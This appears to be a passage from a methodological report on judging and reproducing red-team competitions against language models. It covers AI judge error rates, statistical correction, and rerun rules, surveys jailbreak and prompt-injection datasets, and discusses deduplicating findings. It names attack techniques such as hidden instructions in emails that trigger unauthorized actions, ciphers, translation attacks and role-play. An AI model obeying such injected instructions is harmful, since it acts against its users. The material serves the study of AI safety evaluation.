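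Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models worse at answering. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from reduced ability. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

Still, someone who picked the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each question would nearly always have got a top score, so these results don't mean the models were safe. The experiments are from 2024, and newer models may lose less ability under attack. Even StrongREJECT measures accuracy only indirectly, because a convincing answer can be false.

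Phrase searches can still count failed attacks as successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation attacks on three small models, with 50 requests each. The phrase search counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes, while an AI judge following StrongREJECT's instructions counted four. The researchers read 50 replies from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

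### What a program can check

The most reliable way to decide whether an attack succeeded is to have a program check for a definite event. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited more than 80 people from 14 countries to extract secrets from simulated AI applications. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), each application held a hidden string of text, and participants scored by submitting it. The strings were different for every participant, so nobody could score with someone else's.

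A check like this almost never counts a failed attack as a success, but it can miss a partial success. The IMDA program required an exact match, including capital letters, so an application that revealed half a secret would have counted as secure. Programs can also check whether an agent sent an email or made a payment, as they did in most scenarios of the March 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection. These checks don't work for harms that require judgment, such as whether a story demeans women.

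### How far AI judges disagree

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight AI judges the same 900 replies to attacks and the same instructions. Each judge had to label every reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

On another 900 replies, from a different model, one small judge never labelled a reply as "compliance". Its labels still matched those of the study's reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals and both judges labelled them that way. Of the 128 replies that the reference judge labelled as compliance, the small judge labelled 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals. The instructions described evasion partly as retreating into fiction or disclaimers, and many attacks ask for harmful content in the form of a story. The small judges seem to have labelled replies by their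 fictional form, even when the content was harmful.

A judge can therefore have a high agreement rate and still miss every success. Bin Safi suggests publishing how many replies the judge put in each category, which takes no extra work. If the counts showed hundreds of evasions and no compliance, readers would know to inspect the evasions.

The five larger judges were closer together on the first set, but their rates still varied twofold, from 12.2% to 24.8%. People found more compliance than the reference judge did, 27.1% against 16.5% on the same sample. Where two people labelled the same replies, they agreed on 85% in one set and 79% in the other.

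Some of the variation comes from the rules for classifying replies. For example, a model asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it instead. Bin Safi had to decide whether such replies were refusals or evasions. Counting them as evasions raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points for the same replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more critical of AI judges. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models, kept only the replies that one AI judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. The human labelers agreed that 1,437 of these, about 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but the counts are clear.) On a balanced subset of these replies, four other AI judges did little better than chance.

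That result comes from difficult cases, because one judge had already flagged every reply in the sample as harmful. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But flagged replies are the ones that earn prizes and end up in reports. The human standard was also lenient because the labellers ignored whether the content was technically correct, so some of the 22% they confirmed may be useless too.

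Other studies report smaller errors. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labelled 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. These totals are close, although they can hide mistakes in both directions that cancel out. But *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent judges differed by about 30% in their success rates for two models. A judge's error rate evidently depends on the models, attacks and rules involved, so organisers have to measure it on their own material, using gold-standard items like those in citizen science.

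### When most attacks fail

Even a good judge can be misleading when real successes are rare. Suppose participants make 10,000 attempts, of which 100 truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes but also flags 2% of the failures as successes. It therefore flags 90 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, a total of 288. Only 31% of the flagged attempts are real successes, and the reported success rate is 2.9% when the true rate is 1%.

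Overall accuracy is a poor way to describe a judge when successful attacks are rare. This judge gives the correct verdict on 97.9% of attempts, but a judge that rejected every attempt would be right 99% of the time, because only 1% succeed. Organisers should report the share of successful attacks the judge catches and the share of failed ones it wrongly passes.

Using several judges can greatly reduce these errors. Under the rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile industry association GSMA, three randomly assigned judges reviewed each submission, and two had to approve it. If three judges each had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, a two-out-of-three vote would accept about 97 of the 100 successes and about 12 failures. The share of accepted attempts that were real successes would rise from 31% to 89%.

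AI judges tend to get the same replies wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Three judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on those replies. People can share blind spots too, particularly if they all come from the same profession or country, but a human panel adds a different kind of judge. To save time, organisers could let an AI judge screen all 10,000 attempts and have people read only the 288 it flags.

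Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition let participants appeal against rejections, but GSMA's rules allowed no appeals. Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because nobody appeals against an undeserved prize. In the example, perfect appeals would recover the ten missed successes but leave all 198 false ones, so the share of accepted attempts that were real would rise only to 34%. Organisers therefore also need to audit a random sample of accepted attempts.

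### Correcting the count

If the judge's error rates are known, organisers can estimate the true success rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Let *p* be the share of attempts the judge flags, *s* the share of real successes it catches, *f* the share of failures it wrongly passes, and *t* the true success rate. The flags come from both groups, so

*p* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two statisticians published in 1978:

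*t* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, which is exactly 1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI judges and shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge above, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 16.7%. It would overstate any lower rate, including most of the per-attempt rates in recent competitions.

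*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula with a similar judge, which decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge caught 87.1% of matches and correctly rejected 96.8% of non-matches. At those error rates, the formula lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2% but barely changes one of 20%.

The corrected rate is sensitive to errors in *f*, the share of failed attempts that the judge wrongly passes. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge wrongly passes 2% of failures, organisers who put *f* at 1% get a corrected rate of 2.1%, and those who put it at 3% get a negative rate. Organisers estimate *f* by having people check a sample of attempts, and the sample has to be large. With 500 checked failures and 100 checked successes, a simple version of Lee and colleagues' confidence interval runs from zero to about 2.4%.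 With 5,000 checked failures, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 percentage points either way. Both margins assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person are not.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the formula also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because *s* − *f* is close to zero. If a judge is right 55% of the time on both successes and failures, *s* − *f* is 0.1, so the formula multiplies any error in *p* − *f* by ten.

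If a judge flags nothing, the formula can't help, because with *p* at zero it can only return zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handled transactions for real users, in which the judge found no defects and people confirmed 23.

With only 288 flags, reading all of them may be simpler than correcting the total. That would leave 90 confirmed successes and remove the uncertainty about *f*. Organisers would still need to know how many successes the judge missed, which is harder because the 9,712 rejected attempts contain only ten successes. A random sample of 1,000 rejected attempts would include about one.

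### When participants learn to satisfy the judge

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the contest as on the checked sample. The two sets can differ in how many attacks succeeded, because *s* and *f* describe successes and failures separately. But failures in the contest must be as easy to recognise as those in the sample.

A contest gives participants a reason to make failed attacks look like successes, and they can learn from each verdict what the judge accepts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts really succeed, and that the judge normally flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. Some participants then discover that it tends to flag long, confident replies with numbered steps, even when the steps are useless, and the share of failures it wrongly flags rises to 5%. The judge now flags 585 attempts, or 5.85%. Organisers who correct for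 the judge's errors using the old rates estimate that (0.0585 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 4.4%, of attempts succeeded, when the true figure is 1%.

Repeated attempts can have the same effect without any learning. If someone makes 100 failed attempts at one task and the judge wrongly passes 2% of failures, there is an 87% chance that it will pass at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in an automated attack that generates up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers accounted for false positives.

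Organisers can protect the count of successful attacks by using one judge to award points and another to produce the published figures, and by giving participants no feedback from the second. They can also have people check new samples of verdicts throughout the contest, since error rates measured in the first week may be wrong by the last.

### Singapore's 2024 challenge

IMDA's earlier challenge, in November and December 2024, relied on people to judge whether attacks succeeded. Together with Humane Intelligence, IMDA had more than 350 people from nine countries test four models for cultural bias in English and regional languages: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the method and results.

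Before the event, experts from each country collected examples of local stereotypes and voted on which kinds were most worrying. Those from India added caste to the list, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. Participants then had to write requests that an ordinary user might make, without tricks, using no more than three prompts. A success with one prompt earned three points, and a success with three prompts earned one. Participants flagged replies they thought were biased and gave their reasons. Annotators with half a day's training then marked each flagged reply as harmful or not.

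| Round | Replies flagged | Accepted | Disputed | Share accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 13 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 4 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | not given | 60.8% |

These are shares of flagged replies, so they don't show how often the models produced biased text. IMDA says the gap between 49.2% and 67.2% may be a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the participants' language skills and other factors could have influenced the result.

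One of those factors is who judged the replies. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English replies, while a single annotator from each country scored the regional-language ones. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report*, that annotator belonged to the same six-person delegation as the five red teamers, and the delegations were competing for team prizes. There is no sign that anyone favoured their teammates, but the results could reflect either weaker safeguards or more generous judges. The participants' impressions don't settle the question either. The Indonesian, Malaysian and Singaporean delegations said that harmful replies were easier to get in English, yet IMDA lists all three among the countries with high success rates in their regional languages.

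IMDA used one annotator per language, so nobody could calculate how often two annotators would have agreed. The 17 disputed verdicts, under 1% of the in-person total, don't measure that agreement. IMDA says acceptance rates varied widely between countries because people had different ideas of bias, and it recommends using several annotators. It could also have given every annotator the same set of translated replies, which would have shown which annotators were stricter.

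Some cases would have been hard to judge however many annotators there were. A man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA notes that many people in India look for a partner from their own region. In another case, the model named Shanghai when asked to fill in a Chinese city whose people are rich, and this counted as a successful attack. The answer is arguably accurate, so whether it is harmful depends on one's view of generalising. Several annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" and wondered whether a sliding scale would have worked better.

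IMDA also doubts some of the attacks counted as successful in which participants made the model choose between two groups. The model may have picked whichever group came first. Asking again with the order reversed would test this, because a prejudiced model should pick the same group both times.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

The Dawid–Skene model treats disagreement between judges as error, which suits questions about compliance and accuracy. Organisers can combine the judges' votes on these questions and publish one verdict with an error rate.

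Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), by contrast, treat differences between raters' judgments of harm as part of what they want to measure in *DICES Dataset*. For one of their two datasets, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters came from a range of age and ethnic groups and answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to show whether groups differ.

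Some disagreement between raters is noise. Aroyo and colleagues value disagreement, but they still removed 19 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and others for giving every conversation the same rating. They also found that groups of raters differed in how much their members agreed with each other, though which group agreed most depended on the statistic.

A single verdict can discard a lot of information about how many people object to a reply and who they are. Suppose 30% of a population would object. A panel of three people chosen at random and deciding by majority vote would have a 78% chance of passing the reply, and a second panel might reach the opposite verdict even if nobody made a mistake or changed their mind. The 30% could be three in ten people in every group, or it could be made up of 90% of a minority that is a fifth of the population, along with 15% of everyone else.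 A developer would probably want to know which of these is the case.

For questions of harm, the second view seems right once organisers have removed careless raters. Organisers who accept it should publish the split of votes, describe who voted, and state the rule they used to turn votes into a verdict. They should also show how the success rate would change if the rule required, say, a third of raters to object instead of half. Contests can still award prizes by simple majority, as long as the published data include the votes.

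Breaking votes down by group requires more raters than most contests have. Of the 104 raters in the final DICES pool, 13 were multiracial. If half of them objected to a conversation, the margin of error would be about 27 percentage points. Asking some raters the same question again a few weeks later would help distinguish settled opinions from guesses.

### When experts are indispensable

Most people can tell whether a model refused, but not always whether its answer is accurate, because plausible instructions can contain an error that only a specialist would notice. StrongREJECT avoids this by using questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. The replies are therefore easy to check, but the questions leave out the advanced chemistry, medicine or engineering where a real success would matter most. In those fields, a specialist has to read the reply to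 confirm any claim that a model gave dangerous help.

Judging an attack can also require experts in a language and culture. In the Singapore challenge, Thai participants gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom often compliments someone's experience, but an annotator who didn't know it could have taken the reply for a correct definition. A machine translation would not have revealed the mistake.

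A well-designed task can remove the need for an expert. Shea-Blymyer's questions at DEF CON in 2024 were about invented laws, so the judges could recognise a false answer without legal training.

Experts are best placed to judge accuracy, and organisers should record those judgements separately from the experts' views on harm. A chemist can tell whether a synthesis would work but has no special authority on whether a joke is demeaning. For the DICES dataset, Google's trust and safety experts and the crowd labelled the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues published both sets of labels, so readers can see where the two groups differ.

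## Repeating an attack and reading old jailbreak collections

A correct verdict shows only that one reply broke the rules, not that the attack would work again. That depends on what changes between the first try and the next. A tester can send the same prompt to the same model, reword the prompt, or send the original prompt to a later version of the model, and an attack may work in one of these tests but fail in the others.

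### The same prompt on the same model

Models pick each token partly at random, so identical prompts can get different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of 876 harmful requests on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random choices). The model refused 83% of the time, but its decision whether to refuse changed at least once on 32% of the requests. For *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers collected ten replies to each jailbreak. Most jailbreaks got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five got scores ranging from the lowest possible to the highest.

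Averages can hide this instability. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate of a single try, except at the highest settings, but spread out the success rates of individual prompts. Two exercises could therefore report the same average even if most successful prompts would work again when retried in one exercise but fail in the other.

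Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which players wrote instructions for a model to guard a virtual bank account, then tried to break into each other's accounts. The model ran at temperature zero, yet players who had extracted a correct access code sometimes had to enter it several times before it worked. In the competition described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), the organisers reran every submission at the most predictable settings available and still found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time.

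A filter can also change the result. Many products use a separate program to check messages before or after the model sees them, and a blocked message can look to the user like a refusal by the model. The company can adjust the filter at any time without changing the model or telling anyone.

### A reworded prompt

A developer can stop an attack that works only with its exact wording by blocking that text, but an attack that still works when reworded exploits a more general weakness.

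Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested jailbreaks from public forums on several versions of GPT-3.5 in *Do Anything Now*. The November 2023 version refused most of them. It even refused to add one and one when the question came inside a well-known jailbreak, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. The best of the original prompts worked 48% of the time, but introducing typing errors into 5% of the words raised the best result to 78%. Rerunning only the original prompts would have made the model look much safer than it was.

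Rewording an attack can also make it fail. Tensor Trust players found a rare word that GPT-3.5 couldn't repeat correctly, and adding it to an attack often made the model ignore its instructions. An ordinary synonym probably wouldn't have worked. One failed rewording is therefore weak evidence that a technique doesn't work, so testers should try several.

### A later version of the model

Shen and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3.5 the same forbidden questions, with and without jailbreaks. The table shows how often the model answered.

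| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Plain question | With a jailbreak, on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% |

By November, the model was less likely to answer a question when a well-known jailbreak was added. Success rates also need a baseline from plain questions, asked without a jailbreak. The March version answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying and 90% with a jailbreak, so the jailbreak did not help on that topic, even though the 90% figure alone would suggest that it did.

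Shen and colleagues could make this comparison because they used model versions identified by date. A company may replace the model behind a product's name, so if a tester records only the name, a failed rerun could reflect either an update or bad luck. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example from 2024, in which one automated attack's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% after researchers released the attack texts, probably because of safety patches.

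Even retraining a model in the same way can change which attacks work. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Some shared the same pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and differed only in the order of later training examples. Their failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. When the researchers repeated the pretraining on the same data with a new random seed, the correlation fell to 0.81. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the most effective against its retrained counterpart in only 27% of pairs.

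These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the strongest prompts still worked fairly well when the pretraining seed changed. On the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, a counterpart with a new seed failed only about 7% less often. But a developer who retrains a model may accidentally disable one jailbreak and may strengthen another.

Chang and colleagues also found that they could identify a model's pretraining run 98% of the time from its failure rates on 50 prompts. Testers might therefore detect that a company had switched to a newly pretrained model by repeating a fixed set of prompts. They might not notice if the company had only redone the later training, because the pattern of failure rates persisted through that training.

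### What a record must hold

To check an attack, another tester needs to recreate the conditions in which it worked. A complete record contains:

- the exact model version, the date and time, and the product or interface the tester used
- the settings, including temperature, the limit on reply length and any reasoning mode
- the system instructions, and any documents or tools available to the model
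- the whole conversation, character for character, including what the model did with its tools
- the decision of each filter, separate from the model's reply
- the rule for success, the judge and the verdict
- every failed try, with an anonymous label for the person who made it

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system instructions and settings as part of what is being tested, so changing them means testing a different system. Published research often doesn't report them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks, eight of them from a paper's text alone, and found that some papers omitted details such as how the model picked its words or how many retries the attack was allowed. A gap between the published and rebuilt success rates may come from those omissions.

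Conversations with several turns are harder to repeat, because the model's first reply may differ and the attacker's next message may no longer fit it. A tester can restore the original replies and rerun only the last step, or send the attacker's messages again and let the model answer each one. The first method tests whether the model complies at that point in the conversation, and the second tests whether the whole attack works. The tester should record which method they used.

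*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge that produced one of the more complete public records. Participants emailed hidden instructions to a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message. Each entry lists the model, defences, team and time, and shows which steps of the attack succeeded. One defence was a Microsoft filter that the organisers couldn't release, so they published its decision on every submission. Outsiders can therefore check the analysis, although they can't rerun the complete system.

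### From one success to a rate

Suppose a participant writes 50 prompts, each of which works 2% of the time, and tries each one once. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The participant will naturally submit a prompt that worked, but it is no better than the other 49, and a rerun will fail 98% of the time. Five reruns would produce another success only about 10% of the time.

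Now suppose that one of the 50 prompts is much better and works 80% of the time. On average, the first round produces 0.8 successes from the strong prompt and 0.98 from the 49 weak ones, so a successful prompt is slightly more likely to be a weak one that succeeded by chance. Running every prompt a second time makes the strong one much easier to identify. It has a 64% chance of succeeding twice, while on average only about 0.02 of the weak prompts will, so about 97% of prompts that succeed twice will be strong.

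One rerun can expose a lucky success, but estimating a success rate takes more reruns. A simple rule is to run the unchanged prompt 20 more times, each in a new conversation, and report how many of the 20 succeeded. The original success doesn't count, because it is why the tester chose the prompt. The tester should fix the number of reruns in advance, since stopping after a good run will overstate the rate.

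| Successes in 20 reruns | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 15 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

The lower end of each interval is the success rate at which that many successes or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If all 20 reruns succeed, the lower end is about 83%, the number that gives 0.025 when raised to the power of 20. Twenty reruns are enough to distinguish a reliable attack from a fluke, but not an attack that works 40% of the time from one that works 60% of the time. Fifty successes in 100 reruns would narrow the interval to between 40% and 60%.

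Twenty failed attempts to repeat an attack don't prove that the original success was a mistake. A prompt that works 2% of the time will fail 20 times in a row 67% of the time. It can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can send it to an email assistant 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks from Gray Swan's competition on indirect prompt injection, many failed on the models they had originally beaten, but this shows only that those attacks were unreliable.

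Testers should also send the request without the jailbreak as many times as they send it with the jailbreak, because repetition alone can be enough to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged harmful requests 100 times each at a common default temperature, and half of the requests produced at least one reply that a strict AI judge counted as a success.

### How the main collections came about

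Researchers have gathered old jailbreaks in several ways, and few of the resulting collections contain everything needed for a rerun.

Shen and colleagues collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly from the tags users had attached. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks, but their agreement doesn't show that the jailbreaks worked. In the researchers' tests on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 15 of 55 prompts from the largest groups succeeded more than 95% of the time, while others did much worse.

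In HackAPrompt, the 2023 competition, more than 2,800 people tried to make one of three models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, so a program could judge the result. The organisers kept the prompts people tried in a practice area as well as those they entered for scoring. Tensor Trust also logged everything, including the defender's instructions and the model's full reply.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two large sets of ordinary chatbot conversations for jailbreak tactics. The users had not been asked to attack the chatbots. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and kept only prompts that drew a harmful reply from a small model with light safety training. GPT-4 identified about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in these prompts, which the researchers grouped into about 5,700 distinct tactics. The collection omits attacks that the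 filter missed or that failed on that one small model.

LLMail-Inject ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. In the second phase, the organisers blocked attacks from the first phase and close rewordings of them, so participants had to find new ones. *SoK* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, a much larger collection that pools prompts from 48 sources. It has columns for the system instructions, the user's prompt, whether the prompt is a jailbreak attempt, its source and its tactic, but none for the model, the date or the reply.

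| Collection | Compiled by | Size | Includes failed tries |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Forum and website jailbreaks | Shen and colleagues | 1,405 prompts | No |
| HackAPrompt | Schulhoff and colleagues | 601,757 prompts | Yes |
| Tensor Trust, first release | Toyer and colleagues | 126,808 attacks | Yes |
| Chat-log jailbreaks | *WildTeaming at Scale* | 16,854 prompts | No |
| LLMail-Inject | Abdelnabi and colleagues | 461,640 attempts | Yes |
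| JailbreakDB | *SoK* | 445,752 prompts | Outcomes not recorded |

### What the collections leave out

HackAPrompt shows how much leaving out failed attempts can distort a success rate. Of the prompts that people entered for scoring, 83.2% succeeded, compared with 7.7% of those in the practice area. Someone who saw only the scored entries might conclude that attacks almost always work. Forum posts also usually report only successes, and they lack the rerun that the organisers gave the scored entries.

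Records of failed attempts are also needed to measure how much effort an attack takes, which can't be worked out from a collection of successes. In LLMail-Inject's first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions completed every step of the attack. Teams that eventually beat a given defence first made an average of 89 failed submissions against a text filter and 506 against an AI model that checked for attacks.

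Jailbreak collections may also be missing the best attacks. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to repost their jailbreaks on public sites, to avoid detection. One group of related prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit from Discord. Most public contributors were casual, and 79% of the accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once.

A prompt's origin is often uncertain. The first public post may be a copy from a private group, and JailbreakDB's source label can refer to an earlier compilation rather than where the prompt first appeared. Copies also make some techniques look more common than they are unless researchers separate them from distinct findings. The number of jailbreaks aimed at a model does not show how vulnerable the model is. On FlowGPT, a website that asked contributors to name their target, 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, presumably because so many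 people used it.

Developers also train models on these collections. The WildTeaming researchers used the tactics they found to build 262,000 training examples, which include attacks and harmless requests that resemble them. Chang and colleagues used a public training set containing such data and found that it already included some of the jailbreaks in their planned test. They removed those prompts before testing. Otherwise, a model might have refused them because it had seen them in training, while remaining vulnerable to the same trick worded differently.

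### How techniques arise and spread

Dated records can show where a technique came from and who picked it up. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. In Tensor Trust, players began by simply asking for access. Many switched to a particular role-play within weeks, and later to the rare word that confused GPT-3.5. In HackAPrompt, one team discovered that a very long input left the model too little room to add anything after the required phrase. Prompts then became much longer, probably because other competitors had adopted the trick.

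A larger release of Tensor Trust data, with 563,349 records, shows this copying by individual players. The game let players read every attack on their own account. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the attacks each player received with others circulating among similar accounts at the same time that never reached that player. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, 0.7% of those that had failed against them and 0.03% of those they had not received. Most of this reuse came from people who were already active attackers. The comparison is observational, but a difference this large is hard to explain unless players were copying attacks that had worked on them.

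In 23% of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, the attacker had received the text before first using it. The number of successes in such a game therefore partly measures how quickly a few good ideas spread.

The same data show that attacks become less effective within days. Of the players who returned within a week of a break-in, 78% changed their defence. Afterwards, the success rate of attacks closely resembling the one that had beaten them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) follows general-purpose jailbreaks over ten months. As the jailbreaks changed, the share that an automated detector caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, so the share it missed rose from one in 500 to about one in 18.

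### Old attacks on current models

The success rates from 2023 are out of date, and many of the jailbreaks did not work on every model even then. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes results for a template from JailbreakChat, a website that stopped updating in 2023. The template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests to the open model Vicuna, depending on the set of requests, but never on Llama 2.

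Later tests mostly show a decline in jailbreak success. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally worked less well on newer models. But larger models were better at following elaborate prompts, which could make them more vulnerable to those prompts.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed recipes for disguising a harmful request almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. Like forum jailbreaks, these recipes are weak mainly because they don't adapt to the model's replies. Two other kinds of attack, including one that revised its prompts after failures, succeeded in 5.8% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 2.7% on Fable 5. The rate for the newer Fable 5.1 was 8.2%, so a later version isn't always more resistant.

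Prompt injections from LLMail-Inject have lasted better. When the organisers replayed attacks from the collection on models that had not been in the challenge, the attacks triggered an unauthorised action 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. These figures aren't comparable with the success rate of under 1% in the original challenge, where an attack also had to get past the defences and complete every other step.

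A replay like this can show that a current model is still open to an old attack. But the model may be vulnerable even if every old attack fails, because its developer may have trained it on those prompts and a real attacker would write new ones. To find out how vulnerable a model is today, testers have to write new attacks, for which an old collection can supply ideas. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families of technique, then write 500 new prompts based on them. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 got no feedback on earlier prompts as it wrote new ones, so an attacker who revised the failures would probably have succeeded more often.

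## Duplicates and the flaws nobody has found

When a crowd submits 200 working attacks, many of them may exploit the same flaw, so the organisers have to decide which attacks count as one finding. That decision affects who gets paid and what the data can show about flaws that nobody has reported. If participants keep reporting the same few flaws, they have probably found most of the flaws they are able to find, but if almost every report is new, many flaws probably remain.

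### When two attacks count as one finding

A duplicate is a finding that exposes the same weakness as an earlier one, even if the wording differs. The weakness is hard to observe, so organisers often compare the wording or the technique instead. Which one they use can greatly change how many duplicates they count.

Suppose participants send in 12 valid reports about a company's assistant, which reads email and answers questions from staff.

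| Reports | Attack |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | An email with hidden instructions that claims to come from the IT department, identical each time |
| 4 and 5 | The same email with the names and dates changed, differently in each report |
| 6 | A newly written email that claims to come from the company's lawyers |
| 7 and 8 | Two slightly different versions of an email that presents a harmful action as a step in the user's task |
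| 9 and 10 | A forbidden request that the user types in cipher, with a different cipher in each report |
| 11 and 12 | A forbidden request that the user types in a foreign language, with a different language in each report |

If only identical texts count as duplicates, there are ten findings, because reports 1 to 3 are the only exact match. If similar wording also counts, reports 4 and 5 join the first three and report 7 joins report 8, which leaves seven. Grouping the reports by technique leaves four: false authority, a false step in the task, ciphers and translation. These may have only two causes: the assistant obeys instructions in the emails it reads, and its filter recognises forbidden requests only in plain English.

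By the definition above, the crowd has found two flaws, and an organiser who announces ten vulnerabilities is mostly counting rewordings. The longer lists are still useful to developers who want to train a better filter, because they need varied examples of the same trick.

### Matching by hash, embedding and fix

Gray Swan removed exact copies from its March 2026 competition by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text. This method is fast and reliable, but it would match only reports 1 to 3. Ignoring spaces and capital letters would also catch copies that differ only in those details, but not the changed names in reports 4 and 5.

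An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent what a text means. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, so a program can merge two reports when the angle between their lists is small enough. This would probably match reports 1 to 5. However, embeddings may capture an attack's topic better than its trick. Two emails that use different tricks to get the same file could look more alike than two that use the same trick to get different files. Somebody also has to choose the threshold for merging, preferably by having people label a sample of pairs and picking the threshold that best agrees with their labels.

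Distance from known attacks can also serve as a measure of novelty, and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores attacks this way. A high score doesn't prove that a flaw is new, because an old request in a new cipher may look unlike any known attack.

The techniques in two attacks are easier to compare when each attack is built from labelled parts. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques into 1,500 attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. They measured the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques in both divided by the number in at least one, leaving out any technique used in every attack. If two attacks use three techniques each and share two, their overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

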